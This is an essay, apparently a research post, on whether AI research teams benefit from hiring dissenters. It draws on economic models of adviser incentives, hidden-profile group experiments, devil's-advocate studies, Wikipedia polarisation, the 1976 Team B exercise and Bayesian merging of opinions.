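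If only the adviser sees the result, he hides it when it is moderately unwelcome but reports it when it is strongly unwelcome, because a strong result changes his mind too. If the tool catches 70%, his own estimate becomes 60%, which is already the leader's. Telling her would move her to 65%, so he says nothing. If the tool catches 90%, his estimate rises to 70%, and telling her would move her to 75%. That is closer to his estimate than 60% is, so he tells her.

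The leader can work out that when the adviser reports nothing, he may have found nothing or may be hiding a result that favors the tool. She should therefore raise her estimate a little, away from his opinion, which Che and Kartik call the prejudicial effect. If a search for evidence has an even chance of success, her estimate moves to about 61.5% when she hears nothing, and he hides results between about 63% and 83%. She expects him to hide more than a third of what he finds. But her suspicion gives him another reason to look for evidence he can show her. Evidence is now worth at least 157 to him, about three times what it would be worth to an adviser who agreed with her.

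A dissenter is the better choice for the leader only if his extra effort makes up for the results he hides. A dissenter who finds evidence half the time would reduce her expected squared error by 19.7, compared with 25 if he reported everything. A like-minded adviser reports everything, so he would be equally useful if he found evidence 39% of the time. The leader should therefore prefer the dissenter if a like-minded adviser, being less motivated, would find evidence less often than that.

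Che and Kartik apply the same reasoning to science. It predicts that people with unorthodox views will make more than their share of discoveries because they have more to prove. It also implies that the scientific establishment is right to doubt them until they offer rigorous proof, since they may be holding back evidence against their theories.

### When some disagreement pays

If evidence arrives without any effort, as routine benchmark results might, the best adviser is one who agrees with the leader, because disagreement would only give the adviser a reason to hide evidence. When finding evidence takes effort, Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is better than none. If the difference of opinion is small enough, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain from the adviser's extra effort. The proof doesn't show that an adviser with a very different view is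 better than one who agrees.

Someone who disagrees with the leader has much more reason to look for evidence when it is strong enough to change the leader's mind. The persuasion term is 99% of μ² if the evidence deserves a weight of 0.9, but only about 10% if it deserves a weight of 0.05. The available evidence on the chance of extinction by 2100 is weak, since even the best crux in the adversarial collaboration would be expected to remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. A team would therefore probably get more from an applicant who doubts that its monitoring tool works than from one who only has a different P(doom).

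The leader also has to keep the final decision. An adviser who can make the decision himself can act on his own prior without convincing anyone, so he puts in less effort, which Che and Kartik call complacency. In the example with a public test result, giving the dissenter the decision would cut the test's value to him from 125 to 50, the same as its value to anybody else. A leader who intends to delegate should choose somebody who agrees with her.

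The case for hiring someone who disagrees is weaker when the disagreement is about values. Suppose an adviser shares the leader's estimates but wants her to be more cautious than she would choose to be. He has no reason to expect new evidence to move her in his direction, so he has no incentive to look for more in order to persuade her. If only he sees the evidence, he will still work somewhat harder to avoid her suspicion, but he will also hide some results, which offsets the benefit. In a numerical example by Che and Kartik, a leader does worse with an adviser whose values differ slightly from hers than with one who shares them, although a large difference can be better than none.

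A leader's biases can make an extreme dissenter less useful. If she tends to ignore surprising results, or to take them as a sign that the adviser is incompetent, an adviser with a very different view will expect her to dismiss whatever he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that leaders should choose milder dissenters when they know less about the advisers' ability. That would apply to most junior hires.

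Dissenters may also want more pay, because they work harder and watch the leader make decisions they disagree with. Hiring one is still worthwhile if the leader cares more about getting the decision right, relative to money, than the adviser does.

Che and Kartik offer one piece of evidence for their theory. In a simple regression, majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tended to be longer when more judges dissented, as we would expect if disagreement makes people work harder to persuade. But difficult cases could easily produce both longer opinions and more dissent.

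### What shared beliefs are worth

A research team does more than give advice, and people who agree often find it easier to work together. According to *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010), shared beliefs and values lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more effort in carrying out decisions, faster coordination and better communication. They also make people more satisfied and less inclined to spend time influencing one another. But people who share beliefs and values also experiment less and collect less information.

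Both models imply that like-minded people gather less evidence and share more of it. *Culture Clash* also covers the work that follows a decision. A leader can let a colleague work unsupervised if she knows he would make the same choices, but she may have to check on a colleague who thinks the project is a mistake.

Disagreement can still help when one person chooses a project and another has to carry it out. In a 2009 model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, a decision-maker who needs a willing colleague has more reason to follow the evidence. In an invented example, a research lead must choose between projects A and B, and the evidence is equally likely to favour either. She values a success with A 1.4 times as much as a success with B. An engineer will do the work, and if he dislikes the project, its chance of success falls by a quarter.

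| | Evidence matters a lot | Evidence matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with full effort, if the evidence favours the project | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success with full effort, if it doesn't | 50% | 70% |
| Average success when the engineer prefers A | 65% | 75% |
| Average success when the engineer prefers B | 70% | 70% |

When the engineer shares the lead's preference for A, she always chooses A, even against the evidence. When he prefers B, choosing A against the evidence would mean running a weak project with a reluctant engineer, so she follows the evidence. But he then works half-heartedly whenever the evidence favours A, and her better choices outweigh his lost effort only if the evidence matters enough. The two disagree about which project they would like to succeed, so a difference in values can be useful here, even though it does less to increase an adviser's effort.

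### Why people report what the boss believes

Dissenters already on a team may stay quiet because they are rewarded for conforming. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that employees have an incentive to conform when their employer judges their work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his answer only by comparing it with her own estimate, so she rewards him for answers close to hers.

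This works as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. His best guess at her estimate is then his best guess at the truth, so he has good reason to work hard and report what he finds. Once he learns her view, he can collect the reward by repeating it. If his test of the monitoring tool shows 50% and he knows she expects 60%, he will report something close to 60%. She then has two estimates that agree, and becomes more confident for no good reason.

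AI risk comes close to meeting these conditions. It may take decades to find out whose estimates were right, and many leaders in the field have published theirs.

The blog post also points to a weakness in the model. A boss who wanted honest work should hide her opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests this is because they have bosses of their own, who would think badly of a manager whose subordinates disagreed with her. In that case the manager benefits from conformity, and advising her to hide her views won't help much.

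Economists dispute whether this conformity is inevitable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimally designed contract can make an employee work hard and tell the truth. Few research leaders have anything like such a contract, because they mostly reward people with promotion, authorship and praise. But they can ask everyone to write down an estimate before anyone discusses the question.

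### Choosing, executing and reviewing research

The models have different implications for different jobs. When a team chooses its research agenda, a dissenter can find evidence that like-minded colleagues would have no particular reason to look for. She should advise the person who decides, and she will be most useful if an experiment could settle the dispute, but many disputes about agendas can't be settled that way. If she thinks the team is wrong about whether AI systems will seek power, and no feasible experiment would change the leader's mind, her desire to persuade the leader gives her little reason to run one. The leader could give her a small project of her own instead. By Che and Kartik's reasoning, control over the project would make her complacent, unless she had to persuade the leader with results before getting more money.

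The case for hiring someone who shares the team's beliefs is strongest when the job is to carry out a set agenda. An engineer who thinks monitoring can never work is a poor choice to spend a year building a monitoring tool, because he would need more supervision and probably put in less effort. The main exception is a team whose lead often pursues favourite projects against the evidence, because a reluctant engineer might restrain her.

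Members of a team of believers have no reason to hide results from a leader who agrees with them, but they may want to hide results from outsiders who don't. Che and Kartik's model also applies when a team is trying to persuade an outside audience, such as the scientific community. The team then takes the role of the adviser who disagrees, and it has an incentive to leave out moderately unwelcome results.

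This makes reviewing a promising role for a dissenter. A reviewer doesn't have to be enthusiastic about a project, and one who doubts its conclusions has more reason to look for errors. She may be less keen to mention errors in results that support her own view, so it would help to add a second reviewer with the opposite view. In the earlier example, the adviser who expected 50% hid some of the high results, whereas one who expected 70% would hide some of the low ones. If both saw the same tests, each would have an incentive to report what the other left out.

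It is harder to say how much power a reviewer should have. Landier and colleagues also model a trading floor where a trader picks an asset and a risk manager decides whether to approve it, and they study when this independent control fails. A veto makes a reviewer harder to ignore, but if Che and Kartik are right about complacency, it may also make her lazy, because she can block a paper without convincing anyone. One compromise is to let her delay a paper until she has given written reasons, and to let the leader overrule her. Someone other than the project's lead should judge the reviewer's work, or she will have the same reasons to conform as Prendergast's employee.

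### Assumptions that research teams may violate

Che and Kartik assume that the leader and the adviser know each other's priors. A research leader rarely knows an applicant's prior, because the applicant's stated credence is compatible with many priors. A mistake in either direction makes her misinterpret a report of nothing. If the leader in the example wrongly thinks that her adviser agrees with her, she will stay at 60% when he reports nothing, even though he hides every result between 60% and 80%. If she wrongly thinks that a like-minded adviser disagrees, she will move to 61.5% whenever he truthfully reports finding nothing.

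She may not know her own team's beliefs either. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse why people enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, so that an organisation's norms no longer match what its members think.

Applicants might also exaggerate a disagreement to get the job. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that people may defy instructions to look capable, even without a job at stake. Someone who only pretends to disagree wouldn't bring the benefit Che and Kartik describe, because he doesn't expect the evidence to support the view he puts forward.

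The model also assumes verifiable evidence, meaning that the adviser can hide a result, but once he reveals it, he and the leader agree on how likely it was under each hypothesis. AI researchers often disagree about this. In the first section, Ana thought the results of a set of experiments were ten times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe, while Ben thought they were equally likely either way. If Ana expected Ben to dismiss such results, she would have little reason to run more experiments to persuade him. A leader and a dissenter could reduce this problem by writing down, before an experiment, how each possible result would change their estimates.

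Teams can do more about hidden results. If every experiment goes into a shared log as it runs, an adviser can't easily conceal what he found. In the model, this removes the main drawback of disagreement, and a larger difference of opinion then leads to more effort. But a log can't show a leader the experiments that a dissenter chose not to run because he feared the results.

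## Experiments and cases of teams built to disagree

Economic models predict that a dissenter can make a team look harder for evidence. Psychologists have tested a related idea by forming groups whose members agree or disagree and comparing how often each kind gets the right answer. Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from teams that ended up divided and from a few that were deliberately staffed with people with a particular view.

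### Groups that knew the answer between them

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran the experiment closest to choosing team members by their beliefs, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. In groups of three, 447 students chose a long-haul airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

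Each student in the main groups saw only six of each candidate's attributes. The selection made the best candidate look mediocre, with three good attributes and three bad, and the others look better, with four good and two bad. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem that group members can solve only by combining what they know.

The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes and then named their preferred candidate. The researchers used these preferences to form the groups. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew some things the others didn't.

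| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Control groups whose members saw the whole list | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody started out wrong. A vote before the discussion could not have produced those 12 successes, because nobody would have voted for the best candidate. Groups with a single dissenter succeeded about as often (44%) as groups in which all three members disagreed (43%).

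Video recordings suggest why disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. Their members were also less likely to keep repeating facts that everyone already knew or that supported the option they preferred. In one group that agreed, the members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts.

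The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain than it looks in the table. If disagreement made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would appear by chance about 4% of the time. If one more agreeing group had succeeded, that figure would be 11%. The benefit of having a member who is right is much clearer statistically, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would be right, and students who saw through the misleading information may also have been better at the task in other ways.

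Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found that groups designed to disagree solved a hidden profile 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this experiment tried to create disagreement by giving people different information, which often failed. At most 15 of its 57 groups held the mix of opinions the design called for. In a 2002 study by some of the same researchers, groups whose three members all favored different candidates succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 5% for groups with one dissenter and 0% for groups that agreed. But there were only three candidates, so one member of every group with three different opinions had to favor the right one.

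### What if the team was right?

In the 2006 experiment, all the groups whose members agreed had chosen a wrong candidate. The experiment therefore shows how disagreement helps a mistaken team, but a team leader doesn't know whether her own team is mistaken.

Suppose a team starts out agreeing on an answer that is right 80% of the time. If it adds a dissenter who is also wrong whenever the team is wrong, its success rate in those cases can be expected to rise from 7% to 26% at most. Those cases are only a fifth of the total, so the overall success rate rises by about 4 percentage points. The dissenter would cancel this gain by talking the team out of about one in twenty of its correct answers. Nobody measured how often that happens. If the team started out right only half the time, the gain would be about 9 points, and the dissenter would have to talk it out of almost one in five correct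 answers to cancel it.

The students also had different facts on their sheets, and arguing made them reveal those facts. This made disagreement more useful than it might be elsewhere. Two AI researchers who have read the same papers but started from different priors have fewer unshared facts to reveal, so their argument may only show that they weigh the same evidence differently. A leader who wants the benefit seen in the experiment should therefore ask what an applicant knows that the team doesn't, as well as what she believes.

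Teams also need to combine different views once they are in the open. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. They found that disagreement helped groups distinguish more perspectives. A separate measure, stopping to recap the discussion step by step, helped groups combine those perspectives, and any team can do this without hiring anyone.

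### Asking a colleague to play the sceptic

A leader who wants an opposing view could also ask someone already on the team to argue for it as a devil's advocate. This is much cheaper than hiring, so a dissenting hire has to be better than a devil's advocate to be worth the money. Psychologists use the term "authentic dissent" for disagreement from someone who holds the view and wasn't assigned to argue it.

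Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Some groups of three agreed at the start, and others had a majority and a minority. Separately, some groups used a devil's advocate and others didn't. The researchers measured how strongly groups preferred information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did, and the groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their work on groups of two to seven people, also concluded that a devil's advocate reduces the bias, but by less than real disagreement does.

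The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more pessimistic about devil's advocates. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants sat in fours at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. Each thought she was reading messages from the other three, but the researchers had written the messages in advance. In some groups, one of these supposed colleagues argued for a high sum as her own opinion. In others, she made the same arguments as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

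Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter considered both sides, and more of their thoughts were original rather than paraphrased. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held. Facing the devil's advocate seems to have made them more comfortable with their opinion.

The other experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate works better when she believes what she is saying. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition, during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her assigned position, some knew that she disagreed with it, and others didn't know what she thought. What they knew about her view made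 no significant difference. Participants produced more and better solutions only when they faced a dissenter whom nobody had asked to dissent.

That result should worry anyone who plans to advertise for a sceptic. If a leader hires someone who believes AI risk is overstated, and everybody knows she was hired to say so, she is in much the same position as the devil's advocate who believed her script. Her colleagues may treat her objections as part of her job. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't persuade her to change her mind. A sincere sceptic can change her mind, so the effect might fade as colleagues get to know her. But a leader could avoid the problem by hiring her for an ordinary research post and not announcing her as the team's dissenter.

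Nemeth's experiments have limits as evidence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that reading someone's opposing opinion is different from arguing with that person in a group, and that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better. Nemeth's participants exchanged messages with a script that couldn't respond to what they wrote. The experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group reached the right decision.

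Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. Waddell's *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams using the technique also chose the best solution when their members had different information. But these teams had more personal conflict, which could make the solution harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the right answer is better hidden. Waddell recommends the technique only for teams that are already used to constructive criticism.

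A team may be able to combine authentic and contrived dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied why groups put more money into a failing course of action. Over a series of decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had mixed preferences and also used a devil's advocate. Research teams can be similarly tempted to keep investing in a project that stops producing results after two years of work. A formal turn for criticism may give people who already have doubts an excuse to voice them.

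I would try a devil's advocate before hiring someone to disagree, because it takes an afternoon and there is reasonable evidence that it helps somewhat. The same evidence suggests that it won't fully replace a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

### Polarised editors on Wikipedia

Laboratory groups break up after an hour or two, whereas Wikipedia's editors may argue over an article for years. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied the editors of about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), according to how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured an article's polarisation as the variance of its editors' scores. An algorithm trained on Wikipedians' ratings rated the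 articles' quality on a six-grade scale. It gives the same grade as the human raters 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time.

Articles with more polarised editors received higher grades, after adjusting for length, number of edits, number of editors and editors' average experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

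The factor of 19 is for a one-unit increase in polarisation, which is the largest possible: from a team whose members all have the same score to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used polarisation on that scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and by 2 or 3% for the others.

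Shi and colleagues also analysed the talk pages where editors discuss changes. Polarised teams debated more but were less abusive. They covered a narrower range of topics in more varied language, and more often cited Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement to write from a neutral point of view. These rules, and administrators who can lock a page or ban an editor, may help make the disagreement productive.

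The study found no sign that a team could be too polarised. In a model that allowed the benefit of polarisation to peak and then decline, the peak came at a level higher than 95% of the teams had reached.

Editors who responded to a survey said that when a lone editor tried to correct an article maintained by a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended in a ban. Adding one sceptic to a team of ten believers creates something closer to that situation than to the balanced teams that wrote the best articles.

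*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, a 2023 qualitative comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, reached a similar view of polarisation by a different method. It describes ideological polarisation among the editors of Serbian Wikipedia as one of that Wikipedia's strengths, even though polarisation might be expected to cause edit wars.

### Why the Wikipedia data can't show causation

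The editors chose their own articles. People who are willing to work with political opponents may be more patient or more careful than those who avoid them, and would then write better articles whoever they worked with. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assigned polarised teams might do no better than homogeneous ones. But they argue that this problem is smaller than it looks because Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so anyone who wants to influence what it says about climate change has to deal with whoever else is editing that article.

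That answers only part of the objection, because people still choose which topics to argue over and when to give up. An important topic may attract both committed partisans and skilled editors who don't care about politics, and its importance would then explain the article's quality. Causation could also run the other way, if a good article attracts readers from both sides and some of them start editing it.

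The study's measure of polarisation adds another difficulty, because editors who have written little about politics score close to zero whatever they believe. A team can therefore score as highly polarised only if some of its members have written a good deal about politics, so the measure partly captures how committed the editors are. The adjustment for average editing experience probably removes some of this effect but not all. The scores are also a rough guide to people's politics. Among 28 survey respondents, their correlation with stated party was 0.35.

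To settle whether polarisation improves articles, researchers would have to invite editors from the under-represented side to work on randomly chosen articles. If it does, those articles would improve more than similar ones that received extra editors from the majority side.

### Team B

In 1976 the US government recruited outsiders to challenge its own analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of advisers from outside the intelligence agencies, thought the agencies' official estimates were understating the Soviet Union's progress in strategic weapons. It proposed letting outside experts examine the same data. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, held off the proposal in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

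The exercise known as Team B had three B teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, reviewed how well the procedure had worked. The committee thought the technical teams had been clearly constructive, with give and take on both sides. It was much more critical of the team on Soviet objectives, whose members came from only one part of the range of expert opinion. It thought this choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

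That team also spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although it had agreed to produce alternatives to the current one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate outsiders. A one-sided account then leaked to the press. The committee still wanted outside critiques to continue, but from panels with a broad range of views.

Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement. He thought the exercise was a political attempt to force a bleaker estimate, and that it had discouraged balanced views instead of encouraging dissent. He noted that the agencies already had the right to record their disagreement with an estimate, and often did.

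The committee deliberately didn't judge whose estimates were right. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar who wrote after most of the records had become public, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had turned out to be wrong. *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, quotes his verdict and reports that in 1976 the team described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and predicted that the Soviet military would grow at an awesome pace.

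A declassified review, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, was more favorable to Team B. The reviewers thought that the record of estimates since 1960 supported much of Team B's criticism. But they also thought that Team B had documented it poorly, and that its claim that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet aims was "far too simplistic". Garthoff had hindsight, so his verdict on what the Soviet Union was doing deserves more weight. The reviewers may still have been right that the agencies' methods needed work, and the Senate committee agreed that the estimates needed improvement.

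Che and Kartik's model would predict that dissenters do better on technical questions than on broad ones, because technical evidence is more likely to change somebody's mind. The results fit this prediction, but the teams also differed in their members, and the committee singled out only the objectives team as one-sided, so the case doesn't show which difference mattered.

The clearer lesson is that it matters who chooses the dissenters. Members of the advisory board, which already believed that the estimates were too optimistic, helped select the B teams. The objectives team disagreed with the analysts but agreed with the board that had wanted the exercise. An AI company's executives could do the same thing by bringing in sceptics to review a safety team whose warnings they found inconvenient. The reviewers would disagree with the safety team but repeat the executives' own opinion. To guard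 against this, the executives could let the safety team nominate half the reviewers.

### From an afternoon to years of research

The pilot-selection experiment took about 100 minutes. The students had formed their opinions within the previous half-hour and had no reason to be attached to them. AI researchers may have held theirs for a decade, published them and chosen jobs because of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of argument barely changed either side's estimate of the risk. Disagreement may still make researchers examine evidence more carefully without changing their overall view, but we can't learn from the student experiments how often this happens.

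The students also knew that there was a correct answer and that they would learn it, whereas arguments about AI risk may stay unsettled for decades. The closest parallel in AI research is a narrower question that the available data can answer, such as whether a result comes from a bug or which of three monitoring methods catches the most deception.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that people can be chosen for a group by their opinions only if somebody assembles the group for a particular decision and knows those opinions in advance. A management board makes many decisions over several years, and nobody can change its membership for each one. The same is true of a research team. Someone hired because she doubts that monitoring works may agree with everyone else about which model to study, whom to hire next and when to publish.

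This favours assembling small panels over hiring permanent dissenters. An organisation with forty researchers could ask all of them how confident they are in the claim behind a proposed project, then pick three reviewers whose answers differ. This is the procedure the experiment tested, and the organisation could choose a different three for the next project.

Permanent disagreement also has drawbacks that a short experiment would miss. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn of longer discussions, less cohesion and more conflict, which can lead people to withdraw from the work or from the group. In their experiment, disagreement made discussions about 70% longer. The extra time is easier to justify for one important decision than for every weekly meeting. To get dissenters to speak up, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend a leader who invites participation and a habit of critical discussion. They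 add that such habits might let a like-minded team decide as well as a divided one.

AI organisations could test this on their own work. They could randomly assign each draft paper to either a reviewer who shares its main assumption or an equally experienced reviewer who doubts it. Judges who didn't know which reviewer was which could count the serious errors each found. If sympathetic reviewers found a serious error in 7% of drafts and sceptical reviewers found one in 26%, a trial would need about 120 drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That gap would be as large as the one between groups whose members were wrong but agreed and groups whose members were wrong but disagreed. Few teams write 120 drafts in a year, so several organisations would have to pool their results.

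## Whether a dissenting view lasts

Hiring a permanent dissenter is better than using a temporary panel only if she keeps disagreeing. The disagreement recorded when she was hired can disappear in three ways. New evidence may change someone's mind, her colleagues may persuade her without new evidence, or she may leave. Only the first is good for the team, but the team's average credence can look the same in all three cases.

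### What shared evidence does to a gap

Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

If two people see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, they both add the same number to their log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds doesn't change. This is true even if one is a sceptic who starts with a 0.1% credence in an AI catastrophe and the other is a concerned colleague who starts with 25%.

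| Likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far | Sceptic | Concerned colleague | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 333 |
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 333 |
| 10 | 1% | 77% | 76 | 333 |
| 55 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 90 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99.997% | 1 | 333 |

Alarming evidence with a ratio of 10 triples the gap in percentage points, even though the two people agree completely about what the evidence means. The gap starts to narrow only when the evidence is strong enough to move the sceptic past about 5%. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap from the start. A leader who tracks percentage points could therefore think a dissenter has changed their mind when reassuring evidence has simply made everyone's estimates small.

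The gap between two people's log-odds changes only if they assign different likelihood ratios to the evidence, and then it can grow. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, with two polling experts and an election between two parties that each have two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party nominated the weaker of its two candidates and lowers the estimate to 33%. The second thinks it nominated the stronger one and raises the estimate to 67%. Their likelihood ratios were 0.7 and 1.43, so the gap grew even though neither expert made a mistake.

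The same can happen with AI risk. It would have happened in the adversarial collaboration, whose participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be a good or bad sign.

Shared evidence can even create a disagreement. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people disagree about the chance of some event, which one puts at 10% and the other at 90%. Both give a 50% chance to the claim that a fair coin will match the event, landing heads if it happens and tails if it doesn't. After they see the coin land, one gives that claim 10% and the other 90%. A team whose members all say 20% may have underlying disagreements of this kind that no result has yet exposed.

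### When opinions have to merge

People who start with very different beliefs can still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof. Suppose two people with priors P and Q watch the same stream of data. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events in the distant future. If Q gives zero probability to every event that P does, the person with prior Q should assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If P also gives zero probability to every event that Q does, both people should. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this two-way condition more simply as agreement about which events are possible.

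This is consistent with a fixed gap in log-odds. In the bottom row of the table, the two people's odds still differ by a factor of 333, but their probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

Two people can meet the condition even if their estimates are as far apart as 1% and 99%, but not if one is at exactly 0% and the other at one in a million, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart argue that the condition assumes a lot of agreement from the start, and that rationality doesn't require people to meet it. A leader who meets an applicant with a P(doom) of 0% should at least ask whether the applicant means exactly zero or has rounded.

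The theorem also needs evidence that keeps accumulating until it settles every question at issue, and it puts no limit on how long agreement takes. In a QuantEcon simulation, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, while the true rate is 65%. A different theorem guarantees agreement for a coin with one fixed rate. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. But dₙ, which measures how far their forecasts differ over the whole future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, and by QuantEcon's approximation it would take about 14,000 flips to reach 0.05.

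Nobody will observe 600 extinctions, but a team can run the same kind of test many times on a narrower question. In the earlier monitoring tool example, the leader and her adviser started 10 points apart. After n public tests, their gap would be 10/(n + 1) points, which is 2 points after four tests and 1 point after nine.

Hiring a dissenter because of Che and Kartik's model has a drawback, since the disagreements that motivate her most are also the ones that evidence removes fastest. Once evidence has settled a disagreement, she will have done her job, but the team may need someone else to doubt its next assumption. Her disagreement about extinction by 2100, by contrast, could last her whole career.

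### Asking the same people twice

The median can stay stable even when individuals change their views, since those who become more worried can offset those who become less so. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was, as far as they knew, the first study to ask the same researchers an AI forecasting question twice. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered Grace's 2016 survey and matched 49 sets of answers from 2019 to the earlier ones.

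In the full samples, the date at which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance barely moved between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, from 2058 to 2060. For the 49 people who answered both, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but that shift wasn't statistically significant and may be noise. The full samples may also hide a real lengthening of timelines, because the definition of human-level AI changed. The 2016 question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while most respondents in 2019 were asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical worker. The second milestone is easier, so its date should have been earlier if views hadn't changed.

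Forecasts of nearer events changed much more. The 2019 sample's forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel was about 25 years earlier than the 2016 sample's. But Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how soon a researcher expected such milestones and how soon she expected human-level AI. A dissenter who revises her benchmark forecasts after a surprising year may therefore keep her long-run view.

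The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel offers a larger sample. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

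| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures compare only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so changes in who answered can't explain them. Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts in nine months, while the public fell further behind. Many individual changes cancel out in the averages, since 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level on this scale separates electricity from agriculture, so they could still have changed their minds substantially.

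Some of this movement must be noise, because people rarely give the same probabilities twice. Noise is a particular problem when a team has selected someone for an extreme answer, because her next answer will probably be less extreme. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is r when nothing has changed, her second answer should on average be only r times as far from the applicants' average as her first. For example, suppose that, measuring in log-odds, the applicants' average is equivalent to 20% and r is 0.8. If the team hires someone who answered 1%, her expected answer on a repeat is 1.9%. This would look like movement towards the team's view even if the team hadn't influenced her. The leader can avoid this mistake by asking her twice before she starts and using the second answer as the baseline.

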